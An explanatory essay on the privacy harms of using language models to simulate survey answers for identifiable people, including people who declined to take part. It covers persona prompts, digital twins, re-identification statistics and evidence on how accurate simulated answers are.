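# Privacy harms when language models simulate the survey answers of identifiable people, including those who declined to take part

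## What does it mean for a language model to answer a survey as a real person?

In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun to produce survey answers with language models (software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next, the technology behind ChatGPT). They give the model a description of a person and a survey question, and instruct it to answer as that person would. The result, called a *simulated answer*, looks like an ordinary survey response and goes into the same kind of data file, but nobody gave it. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, a professional body for pollsters, distinguishes between the two. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated answer as a model-based approximation of what a person might say, and a survey response as a direct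 observation.

The description given to the model may fit a general type of person, or it may come from the record of one living individual. In the second case, the simulated answer can look like a statement of what that individual thinks.

Suppose a polling firm invites a woman named Joan to take part in a survey on abortion, and she refuses. The firm knows from the list it used to find her that she is 58 and Catholic and lives in a rural county. She has told the firm nothing about her views on abortion, but it can have a language model produce an answer from her description within seconds.

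### From a profile to a row of data

Joan's *profile*, the set of attributes that describes her, might be stored in a database as four entries: 58, female, Catholic, rural. A template turns these entries into a sentence such as "You are a 58-year-old Catholic woman living in a rural county." That sentence and the instruction to answer as the person described form a *persona prompt*. Real prompts are often much longer. The prompts in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) address the model as a resident of Baltimore, then give one actual resident's profile and previous survey answers, each with the original question and its answer options. The new questions come last.

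The firm then adds its own question, such as whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. It also has to specify the format of the reply so that a computer can read it. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that calls for the number of the chosen option and a sentence or two of reasoning "grounded in the profile". With a prompt like that, the firm would get an invented reason for Joan's view as well as the view itself.

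Next comes the calculation. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Multiplying the probabilities of the fragments that make up "illegal in most cases" gives the likelihood of that whole answer, and the other options work the same way. Researchers can read these numbers directly when they run a model on their own machines. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, an audit of what personal data such prompts need, rescale the likelihoods so that the valid options add up to one:

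p(k) = L(k) / [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K)]

Here L(k) is the likelihood of the full text of option k, and K is the number of options. If the four likelihoods for Joan were 0.020, 0.054, 0.090 and 0.036 (made-up figures), they would sum to 0.200, and the rescaled probabilities would be 10%, 27%, 45% and 18%.

The firm can keep all four probabilities and average them over many simulated respondents to estimate a whole group's answers, without choosing a single answer for Joan. Or it can reduce them to one answer, either by drawing an option at random according to the probabilities or by applying a cut-off. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2022), the study that started this line of work, recorded the model's probability for each presidential candidate and then applied a cut-off of 0.50 to obtain a vote, so probabilities of 51% and 99% for a candidate became the same vote.

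Many users never see the probabilities. They send the prompt to a commercial model and take the text it returns, assuming that each call works like a random draw from the people who fit the description. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested that assumption on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They ran 100 pairings of a persona with a question 50 times each, and in 57% of the pairings the model gave the same answer every time. So the firm would learn very little from running Joan's prompt again about how much women of her description disagree with one another. Jang and colleagues also asked the model, in one call and with no persona, what share of the whole population would choose each option. This came closer to the real survey results, and it simulates no individual.

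Finally, the answer becomes a row of data. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (Venkat, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free website that automates the whole procedure. A researcher uploads a questionnaire, picks a set of simulated respondents and downloads a spreadsheet in the same format as human responses. The researcher can also open a simulated respondent's record and ask that respondent follow-up questions. Two smaller features matter for someone like Joan. Before a run, the researcher can remove parts of the questionnaire that make no sense to simulate, and the paper gives the consent form as one example. After a run, the site flags any compulsory question left blank as a defect, which the researcher can fix by running it again. This is sensible engineering, because a blank from a model is a formatting failure, but it means the software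 makes no allowance for a respondent who would rather not answer.

Joan's row would now list her as 58, female, Catholic and rural, with the answer "illegal in most cases." It would no longer show the 45%, and it would show her refusal only if the firm added a column to mark the answer as simulated.

### Invented people, digital twins and extended surveys

How much that row has to do with the real Joan depends on the design that produced it.

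*Silicon sampling* uses many persona prompts in place of a sample of human respondents. The researcher wants the totals, so the profiles can be fictional as long as their mix of ages, religions and other traits matches the population. In the original study, however, Argyle and colleagues took their profiles from real participants in American surveys and created one "silicon subject" from each. They did not claim to simulate any specific individual, but every simulated answer in their data is still based on one real person's profile, and another researcher could read the file person by person. Suchecki and Florès (2026) deliberately matched simulations to individuals in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared each one with that participant's own answers.

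A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent built to stand for one real person, usually from that person's record and earlier answers. ExploraTwin's standard collection draws on people who each answered about 500 questions, and a researcher can give the model the full record, a paragraph summarising it, or only the demographic attributes. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) describes inputs ranging from a single demographic attribute to the transcript of a two-hour interview. In one well-known set of twins, adding interviews and survey answers to demographics raised accuracy on withheld questions from 60.4% to 72.8%, according to *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026). By comparison, people retaking the survey matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the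 time.

*Survey extension* uses a model to supply answers that participants in a real survey did not give. Each simulated respondent stands in for a person whose record the researcher already holds, as Wang and colleagues point out. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) uses the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, and distinguishes three kinds of missing answers that a model could fill in. A participant may have skipped or refused a question. The survey may have omitted the question in a given year, so we don't know, for example, what its respondents in the 1970s thought of same-sex marriage. Or the survey may never have asked the question.

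Kim and Lee's method also shows that simulating a respondent does not require a written description, such as "58-year-old Catholic woman". They trained a small network on top of a language model. The language model converts the text of each question into numbers, and the network learns a separate list of 50 numbers for each participant from the answers that participant did give. The network combines the numbers for a new statement with the participant's list and another list for the year to calculate the probability that the participant would agree with the statement.

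Statisticians have long used *imputation*, which means estimating missing values from patterns in the values they have. Rothschild and colleagues consider imputation with a language model riskier because it doesn't use an explicit statistical model whose assumptions others can inspect, and because a prompted model may extrapolate well past the human data. A language model will also produce an answer to any question, even without the related data that statistical imputation needs, which makes it far easier to ask about topics the survey never covered.

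The designs overlap. In 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, built digital twins of the members of its own survey panel. It gave a model each member's profile and earlier answers and had the model complete new questionnaires as that person, which made the exercise a survey extension as well.

### Who builds simulated respondents, and why

Pew did this to test the method, as Smith (2026) explains in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Smith also says that speaking to the public remains essential to measuring its opinion. Two days earlier, Deane (2026) had restated Pew's policy in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*: "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys."

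Several companies sell simulated survey answers. YouGov (2026), the international polling company, advertises a service called Parallax, in which AI twins answer a client's questions instantly and live panel members validate the results in 30 minutes. Simile, Toluna and Qualtrics also sell products in this field. Rothschild and colleagues report that some vendors market samples with no human respondents. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions start-ups in the area already valued at around $1 billion.

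Political campaigns are another likely customer. Interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab says a party that wants a simulated focus group can have a chatbot invent voters, simulate a population with the right statistical make-up, or build twins of actual voters. Novelli prefers the simulated population and, speaking as a voter, says of the twin, "you're trying to replicate me as an individual." The interview is better evidence that campaigns could buy these simulations than that any have done so.

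Simulating respondents is attractive mostly because it saves money and time. Venkat and colleagues put the running cost of their platform at about one cent per simulated respondent. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company in the business, say that the technique can cut months of fieldwork to a few days. Real respondents have also become harder to recruit. Pew's main American panel, one of the more carefully run, has a cumulative response rate of 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). Going back to people who did answer is also difficult because of dropout, survey fatigue and the rising payments needed to bring them back, according to *Aplaud* (2026), a paper on predicting individuals' answers. The savings are limited because ordinary online panels are still fairly cheap, as Rothschild and colleagues observe. They expect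 some researchers to accept more error once a simulated answer costs less than a human one.

Another motive bears directly on Joan. Kim and Lee suggest that accurate prediction could let researchers study opinions on sensitive issues "without directly asking them", particularly where direct questions produce poor answers or none. For a survey methodologist, this is a remedy for missing data, but some of that data is missing because people chose not to provide it.

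### Four kinds of people behind the data

The people whom a simulated answer can touch stand in quite different positions.

- **Source respondents** gave the real answers on which someone trained or tuned a model, or which someone placed in a prompt. They agreed to take a survey. Whether they agreed to have a model continue it for them is another matter.
- **Panel members with gaps** took part but left a question out, or never received it. In the grids that Kim and Lee use to set out the problem, every gap appears as the same question mark. A person who overlooked a question, one who refused it and one who never saw it all look alike to the model.
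- **Decliners** received an invitation to a survey, or a question within one, and refused or did not reply. Joan is a decliner. So is a panel member who answers everything else and deliberately passes over the question on abortion. Silence is harder to read than refusal, because some people who never reply simply missed the letter.
- **People never approached** had nothing to accept or refuse. Anyone with enough information to write a profile of them, from a customer database for example, can still generate their answers.

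Wang and colleagues observe that research on synthetic surveys has treated privacy mainly as proper data handling, which includes obtaining consent, removing names, signing data-use agreements and running models on local machines. Those precautions suit source respondents, whose answers could be mishandled, but Joan gave no answers. Her interest is in *inferential privacy*, which means not having others work out a person's undisclosed facts or attitudes from other information. Does the firm intrude on that interest when it generates a view on abortion for her, even if the view is wrong? And does her refusal give her a stronger complaint than that of a neighbour whom the firm never contacted?

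## When does a demographic profile become a claim about one identifiable person?

The "illegal in most cases" in Joan's row is a claim about what Joan thinks only because it combines two steps that are easy to confuse. The first is an *inference* that someone with these attributes probably opposes abortion, because people with them tend to. The second is a *link* that identifies the row as Joan's. The inference alone would give the firm a generalisation about rural Catholic women in their fifties, of a kind that pollsters publish all the time. If the firm had only the link, it would just have an entry for Joan in a list.

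The language model only infers an answer, and the firm's software links that answer to Joan. The software keeps a respondent number with each prompt it sends, so the answer is recorded in her row even if the prompt leaves out her name and address. Leaving out her name hides it from the company that runs the model, but not from the firm.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately gave the model another respondent's demographic profile, then compared its answer with the original respondent's. The link to the original respondent was exact even though the profile described someone else, which shows that describing a person and linking an answer to them are independent steps.

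### Where the link comes from

When a model is used to extend an existing survey, each demographic profile is linked to a person before anyone writes a prompt, because the operator already holds a record for each respondent. For Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, the company surveyed 2,000 American adults and then had a model impute their attitudes from their demographic traits. The report compares totals, but the model's totals come from answers it generated for each of these real people.

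Companies that run standing panels hold a lot of material for persona prompts. SSRS (2025), an American research company, publishes a "look book" of the profile variables it maintains on its panel members to help clients plan more targeted studies. A company with records like these could write a detailed persona prompt for every member without asking them any new questions.

A survey panel can identify its members even when they ignore a particular survey. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 of the 4,069 panel members sampled for a June 2026 survey responded. Pew already knew who the other 581 were because they were on the panel. Unlike Pew, a company with no policy against simulated answers could generate answers for the missing 14% and add them to each person's record.

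Joan never joined a panel, so in her case the link comes from the list the firm used to find her. A voter file, the list of registered voters that American campaigns work from, is a similar source. According to *The Voter File Can Tell You Who to Reach* (2026), a column in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, campaigns mostly settle for party affiliation, voting history and whether a voter has a cell phone. The file has no field for a voter's current top issue, which would be far more valuable to campaigns.

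A campaign could fill that gap by simulating an answer for each voter and saving it beside the voter's real name. The trade column also points out that two voters with similar profiles and voting histories may have entirely different concerns, which is a good reason to distrust the simulated answers.

Some of the lists that pollsters use have no names on them. A *sampling frame* is the list from which a pollster draws the people it will invite, and the frame for Pew Research Center's main panel is a Postal Service file of addresses, which Pew estimates covers 90% to 98% of the population. Pew picks households from it at random and asks for the adult with the next birthday. If the household throws the letter away, Pew has the address but can't tell from the frame which adult it invited. In a home with three adults, a simulated answer for "the person who declined" would have a one-in-three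 chance of being about the right one, unless someone matched the address with another database. Joan's firm knows her age and religion, so it must have started from a much more detailed list.

A link can also come from the description itself, when its combination of attributes fits only one person. Suppose Joan's prompt names her county, which has 10,000 adults (all figures here are invented). About 5,000 are women, perhaps 100 of those are 58 years old, and if a fifth of them are Catholic, Joan is one of 20. If the prompt adds that she is a widowed vet, most people in the county could name her. If it says only "a rural county", the same description fits thousands of women across the country. Whether a description identifies someone depends on how finely its attributes divide people, and the number of attributes is a poor guide to that.

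A profile can match a real person by accident. Wang and colleagues print a sample persona of a 67-year-old widower with an arts degree who is out of the workforce and lives in a specific San Diego ZIP code. The persona is synthetic, but a real man may well fit it. It becomes a claim about him only when somebody decides that he is the person described.

### How quickly ordinary attributes single people out

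Wang and colleagues took 1,000 respondents from a public release of Pew's panel data, which contains 6,878 people's answers to a 2019 survey on economic inequality, and checked whether anyone else in the file had the same combination of attributes. They repeated the check with eight of each respondent's survey answers included, because their prompts contained eight earlier answers as well as a profile. They also estimated how many American adults share each profile, using the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Each record in that survey has a weight for the number of people it represents, so they added up the weights of the records that matched the profile exactly.

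| Information in the prompt | US adults sharing the profile (median) | Unique in the file on the profile | Unique on the profile plus eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier answers, no profile | – | – | 18.0% |
| 4 fields: region, sex, age group, education | 1,509,304 | 0.1% | 90.4% |
| 7 fields: adds race or ethnicity, citizenship, place of birth | 776,456 | 6.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 fields: adds marital status, employment, household income | 21,211 | 46.6% | 99.5% |
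| 15 fields: adds metropolitan residence, parenthood, religion, attendance at services, born-again identification | no estimate | 94.5% | 100.0% |

The jump in the second row looks odd at first. Four fields single out almost nobody and eight answers single out fewer than one person in five, yet together they single out nine in ten. The reason is that the two sets of facts divide the file along different lines. Suppose that 40 other people in the file share a respondent's four fields and 60 others share the same eight answers. If the two sets of facts were unrelated, the expected number of others who match on both would be

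40 × 60 / 6,877 ≈ 0.35

so the respondent would most likely be alone. In reality answers and demographics are related, which makes matches somewhat more common than this, but the crowd still thins out very fast.

A respondent can be unique in the file without being identifiable. The country has about 250 million adults, and the file includes only one in roughly 36,000 of them. A ten-field profile shared by 21,211 adults will appear in a sample of that size about 0.6 times on average. A respondent with that profile will therefore often be the only one in the file, even though some 21,000 other adults also fit it. Someone who finds the row and has no other information can't tell which of these adults it belongs to.

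Some people are easier to single out by their profile than others. About 13% of the respondents had a ten-field profile that fewer than 1,000 adults share. The table has no estimate for fifteen-field profiles because the Census Bureau's survey doesn't cover some of those fields, including religion.

Outside knowledge can link a profile to one person. For example, a woman may know that her brother answered the 2019 survey. She probably also knows his details for all fifteen fields, which match only one row for 94.5% of respondents. The thousands of similar men outside the file don't matter, because she knows her brother is in it. If someone had added simulated answers to that row, she could read those as his too.

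A stranger would find it much harder to identify someone. The 90% figure applies to somebody who knows all twelve facts, and few strangers know whether a man has a savings account or how much he thinks jobs affect the economy. The company that runs the model does receive all twelve, but it would also need a list with names and some of the same facts to identify anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts describe how many people share a set of values and do not model what an adversary knows. I would read the counts as a warning about how little outside knowledge identification takes, not as the share of people who could actually be named. Whether the law treats such people as identifiable is a separate question.

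The operator of a survey extension has the respondent numbers, so it would know whose row it was looking at no matter how many people shared the profile.

### Measuring the inference and the link separately

The *bit*, a unit from information theory, can measure how much uncertainty remains at each step. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Suppose that the firm wants Joan's answer to a yes-or-no question: should her state restrict abortion further? Half of all adults say yes. Among adults with her profile, 70% do. The firm then buys some answers that Joan gave years ago to a consumer survey, and among people who share both her profile and those answers, 85% say yes. (These figures are invented too, and they are meant as true shares of real people. A language model's own probabilities may be quite different.)

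If p is the probability of a yes, the uncertainty about the answer, called its *entropy*, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The formula gives the average surprise of an answer. An answer with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so less likely answers are more surprising. If the probability of a yes is 70%, a yes has 0.51 bits of surprise and a no has 1.74. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74, or about 0.88 bits.

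| What the firm knows about Joan | Probability of yes | Uncertainty about her answer |
|---|---|---|
| She is an adult | 50% | 1 bit |
| Her profile | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| Her profile and earlier answers | 85% | 0.61 bits |

The increase from 50% to 70% means the profile has removed only about an eighth of the uncertainty. More than half remains even with the earlier answers.

The link between a profile and a person can be measured on the same scale. If N people fit a description and each is equally likely to be the one meant, the uncertainty about who it is is log₂ N bits. For one person among 250 million adults, that is about 27.9 bits. For the median respondent in Wang and colleagues' sample, the four-field profile reduces the uncertainty to 20.5 bits and the ten-field profile reduces it to 14.4. For Joan it is zero, because the firm took her profile from a list and kept a record of which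 row it came from.

From the profile alone, the firm can be certain that its claim is about Joan but have little idea whether the claim is true. It has zero bits of uncertainty about who she is and 0.88 bits about what she thinks.

A profile can also predict an answer with near certainty without identifying anyone. Suppose that 99% of people with some four-field profile would say yes to a question. The uncertainty about the answer is then only 0.08 bits, but the profile may fit a million and a half people. The prediction remains a statement about a group until someone comes across a person who fits. A canvasser who can see that a woman is in the right age group, and learns at the door that she has a degree, can apply the 99% figure to her on the spot, even if no database contains her name.

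An operator who adds attributes to improve predictions may mostly make the rows easier to link to individuals. In the 2019 file, adding the fifteen fields to the eight answers raised the share of unique respondents from 18% to 100% but lowered the median model's error in predicting individual answers by only 3%.

Entropy has limits as a measure of what the firm has learned about one person. More information reduces uncertainty on average across many people, but it can increase uncertainty about a particular person. If Joan's earlier answers had lowered the probability that she would say yes from 70% back to 50%, the firm's uncertainty would have returned to one bit. Entropy also doesn't depend on whether the guess is right. Suppose Joan would have said no. The firm gave that answer a probability of 50% at the start, 30% once it had her profile and 15% once it had her earlier answers, so the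 surprise of her true answer rises from 1 bit to 1.74 and then to 2.74. Her profile and earlier answers are accurate, but they make the firm more confident in the wrong answer.

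## How often does the model give the answer the person would have given?

The firm can't check the answer in Joan's row, because only Joan could correct it and she declined to take part. For people who did take part, researchers can hold back a person's real answer to a question, have a model simulate it and compare the two. Nearly all the evidence on accuracy comes from such tests, so it describes people who answer surveys.

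A vendor can show a client excellent totals without knowing much about any individual, and the best available guesses about individuals can add up to a bad poll. Suppose that 100 women share Joan's profile and that 70 of them would say yes to further restrictions on abortion. A program that assigns yes to 70 of the women at random gets the total exactly right, but it gives only about 58 of them the answer they would have given (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A program that assigns yes to all 100 gets 70 of them right but overstates support by 30 points.

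Many simulations get the totals wrong too. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 adopt personas and rate social and political groups as those people would. The average ratings were close to a real survey's, but the simulated answers varied too little and made statistical analysis unreliable. Elections are a better test because nobody knows the results in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that across 14 races, synthetic polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people, and a 1.9-point gap over 14 races could be partly luck.

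### Scoring a guess about one person

The simplest measure is the share of answers that the model gets right. On a rating scale, researchers often give partial credit for a near miss. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model chose 6, the model was off by one step out of a possible six and scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Such scores make the model look more accurate than it is, because even a random answer is usually close enough to the person's answer to earn partial credit.

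The *Brier score* grades the model's probabilities instead of a single answer:

Brier score = sum over all options of [p(k) − y(k)]²

Here p(k) is the model's probability for option k, and y(k) is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. The invented probabilities for Joan's four options on abortion were 10%, 27%, 45% and 18%. The score is 0.42 if she would have chosen "illegal in most cases", the 45% option, and 0.78 if she would have chosen "legal in most cases", the 27% option. Giving each option 25% scores 0.75 whichever she would have chosen, so a model that favours the wrong option can do worse than an even split.

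*Correlation across people* measures how well the simulated answers distinguish one person from another. It is close to 1 when the people who gave high ratings also have high simulated ratings, and close to 0 when the real and simulated ratings are unrelated. Its square is the share of the variation between people that the simulated answers account for, so a correlation of 0.2 means they account for 4%. A model that gives everybody the most popular answer may get a large share of answers right without distinguishing between people at all.

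People don't always give the same answers when they retake a survey, so some researchers divide the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, its *relative accuracy* is 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is fair because nobody can predict an answer that changes from one week to the next. But a reader who sees only the 85% could easily miss that almost a third of the simulated answers were wrong.

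### Twins built from interviews and long questionnaires

The best-known result in the field is a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. It comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a digital twin from each transcript. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of this literature, the twins had no advantage in predicting how people played economic games.

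Demographics alone can produce a high relative accuracy. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* describes twins whose relative accuracy was 76% with demographics alone and 92% with interviews and survey answers added.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, since published in *Science Advances*) raises another doubt about the 85%. Park's data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If someone spends ten minutes of an interview talking about abortion, a model given the transcript has little left to predict about their answers on that topic.

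Peng and colleagues ran a larger test with twins built from more than 500 answers per person. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share a particular article or likelihood of applying for a particular job. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart. The researchers also tested prompts with less information, and random answers generated without a model.

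| Source of the simulated answers | Accuracy, with partial credit | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Compared with demographics alone, the 500 answers made no reliable difference to accuracy. An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.014 higher than that of a model given no information about the person (0.734), and random choice scores 0.629.

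The twins did capture something individual, as the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The long record raised the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, so the share of variation between people that the twins explained rose from about 2% to about 4%. Peng and colleagues compare the result to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' averages weren't much use either, since they missed the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from averaging ten real people's answers.

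Park's study reports a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues explain that it measures something else, because Park's team calculated it across questions for each person. A survey might ask about free school meals, which nearly everyone supports, and a tax on bread, which nearly everyone opposes. A model that gives every respondent the popular answers will correlate strongly with each of them across the questions, although it can't tell any two of them apart. The correlation across people is the relevant one for someone worried about what a firm can learn about her in particular.

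Researchers at Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, also simulated 996 Americans, first with no information about them, then with their demographics, and then with interview transcripts as well. They concluded that simulation suits exploratory work but can't replace measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific has the same commercial interest in that conclusion as Verasight.

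### How far a profile can go

Better models might improve on these results, but only up to a limit, because people with the same profile give different answers. Suchecki and Florès estimated this limit by predicting real Europeans' answers to 15 attitude questions from the same attributes that their language models received, which included personal values as well as country. The attributes accounted for 19.2% of the variation in people's answers, so the typical answer for a profile has a correlation of √0.192, or about 0.44, with the answers of the real people who fit it.

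The language models fell well short of that. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.28 with the matched individuals, and GPT-5-mini had 0.26. Both did much better at the typical answer for each profile, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.55. If a prediction draws on nothing but the profile, these figures should fit together as follows:

correlation with the person = correlation with the typical answer × correlation between the typical answer and the person

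This gives 0.59 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 ≈ 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, each within about 0.02 of the correlation that Suchecki and Florès observed. The models therefore predicted individuals' answers about as well as expected from how well they guessed the typical answer. A stronger model with the same profiles could raise the correlation from 0.28 towards 0.44, but it would need more information about the person to go far beyond that.

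The simulated answers were also too predictable. The profile affected them 2.4 to 3.2 times as strongly as it affected real people's answers, measured against the spread of human answers. Human answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and simulated answers along about five. Real people hold combinations of views that nobody would guess from their profiles, and simulation loses much of this variety. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, also found distortion when they compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Running the same prompt again doesn't restore the missing variety. In Suchecki and Florès's test, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the profile didn't explain.

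### What happens when the profile belongs to someone else

Correlations can't show whether a model takes its answer from the person or from the group named in the prompt, because people usually belong to the groups in their profiles. Wang and colleagues used swapped profiles in their experiment to separate these two sources.

Sixty-three of the questions came from Pew's 2019 survey on economic inequality, and 27 came from a 2023 American survey on national identity and citizenship, which had 1,513 respondents. Each person's prompt included eight earlier answers, which a fixed rule chose regardless of their content. Only the profile changed. The model received the person's own 15-field profile, the profile of a randomly chosen respondent, or no profile at all. In further runs, a census record or an invented persona replaced the profile.

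The study used both surveys to test eleven models that the researchers could run on their own machines, but only the Pew survey to test three commercial models (GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5). It scored the probability each model gave to every option, rather than a single chosen answer.

To find out how much the same information could reveal in principle, Wang and colleagues also fitted an ordinary regression, a statistical formula that turns a person's attributes and earlier answers into a probability for each option. They used four-fifths of the respondents to predict the answers of the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until everyone had a prediction. Each prediction used other people's answers to the same question, which the language models did not have, but not the person's own answer.

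Adding the person's own profile improved predictions of individual answers only slightly, lowering the median model's Brier score by 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra improved about twice as much as the median. A small gain makes sense when a model already has eight answers, because those answers carry much of the information in the profile. Wang and colleagues report that Malone and colleagues (2026), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, likewise found that demographics improve predictions only slightly once a model has a person's earlier answers.

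The same figures suggest that the original predictions were poor. The 3% improvement was a drop of about 0.026 in the score, which implies a starting score of roughly 0.85. This estimate is rough because both numbers are medians across eleven models. Splitting probability evenly among the options would score 0.50 on a question with two options and 0.75 on one with four. To do worse than that, a model has to put a lot of probability on wrong answers.

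### Label-following

The profile mattered far more for differences between groups. In the Pew survey, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than people earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers that the models produced from swapped profiles by income in two ways. The gap was 51 points when they used the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they used the real income of the person whose eight answers were in the prompt.

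They repeated this regrouping test for every group difference of at least five points that was clearly present in the human data. The Pew survey had 1,281 such differences and the other had 1,268.

| How the researchers sorted the answers from swapped profiles | Real differences reproduced, Pew survey | Real differences reproduced, national identity survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, by the profile in the prompt | 36% | 25% |
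| Language models, by the actual person | 12% | 12% |
| Regression, by the actual person | 27% | 15% |

This pattern is *label-following*, which means answering mainly from the group named in the profile and little from the individual described. Some of it is unavoidable. Any method that has learned that income predicts investments will make errors when given a false income, and the regression followed the false labels too. But the regression also drew more information from the eight real answers, especially in the Pew survey, so those answers contained information about the person that the language models didn't use.

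Label-following undermines a common way of validating simulated respondents, in which a vendor shows that its twins reproduce known gaps, such as those between rich and poor or young and old. Wang and colleagues replaced each person's profile with a stranger's and sorted the answers by the stranger's groups. Most of the differences the models had got right with people's own profiles still appeared, 80% of them in the Pew survey and 57% in the other.

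### Religion and ethnic origin

Even with the right profile, the models reproduced only 41.8% of the real group differences in the Pew survey, against 22.6% without a profile. Most of the differences they produced were too small, and the median model's were about a fifth of the real size. For example, White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to reject reducing economic inequality as a government priority. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other, while the regression put them 17 points apart.

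The median model reproduced 76% of the group differences on questions about people's circumstances, such as their debts and savings, but 22% on questions about their attitudes to matters such as the causes of inequality and the duties of government. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%. Wang and colleagues suggest that circumstances follow closely from income, age and education, whereas attitudes vary widely within every group. They sorted the questions into these categories by wording in an exploratory analysis, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

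The models were worst at reproducing differences by religion and ethnic origin. In the Pew survey, the typical simulated difference in attitudes between religious groups was zero. In the national identity survey, simulated differences by ethnic origin were about 1% of their real size. Overall, about one in nine of the clear differences the models produced were in the wrong direction, but this rose to about a quarter for religion in the Pew survey and almost half for ethnic origin in the national identity survey.

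In the survey, for example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models reversed this difference. People of Mexican origin were more likely than people of English origin to say that American ancestry is important for being truly American, and six models reversed that difference. The regression reversed none of the differences by ethnic origin, so the survey answers don't support those reversals. The models may have learned them from associations in their training text.

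EU law also counts religious belief and ethnic origin among the special categories of personal data, which it protects most strictly. Wang and colleagues observe that a researcher who puts these details in a prompt discloses people's most sensitive attributes and gets some of the least faithful accounts of their views in return.

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models predict individuals' views on policy. The predictions were much worse for people with less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, and small changes in the wording of the prompt severely affected the answers. People whose politics are unusual for their background may also have the most reason to keep their views private.

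Larger models made fewer of these errors. Wang and colleagues tested five model families at two sizes, and in each family the larger version reproduced more of the real differences in the Pew survey, by 6 to 18 percentage points. The best model reproduced about 60% of them, compared with 82% for the regression. GPT-6.1 Terra did no better than the best freely available model.

### Why Pew found exaggeration where others found flattening

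Pew's experiment seems to contradict all this. Pew compared the digital twins of its panel members with the panel itself by race, age and party. The twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal, Smith reports. They also did a poor job of estimating the public mood and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults, according to Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

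Much of the conflict may come from how each study turned probabilities into answers. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and that a model gives each person in the first group a 55% chance of supporting it and each person in the second a 45% chance. If a researcher averages the probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, the groups differ by 10 points, half the real gap. If the researcher instead uses the same probabilities to record the more likely answer for each person, everyone in the first group supports the policy and everyone in the second opposes it, a gap of 100 points.

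Pew drew one answer per person. In theory, if a model gives two answers chances of 55% and 45%, random draws will average out to the same split. But a commercial model may give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. A single draw from such a model comes close to recording the likelier answer. Wang and colleagues say Pew's single draws can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity, but they did not run their own models that way, so this explanation is likely but not proven.

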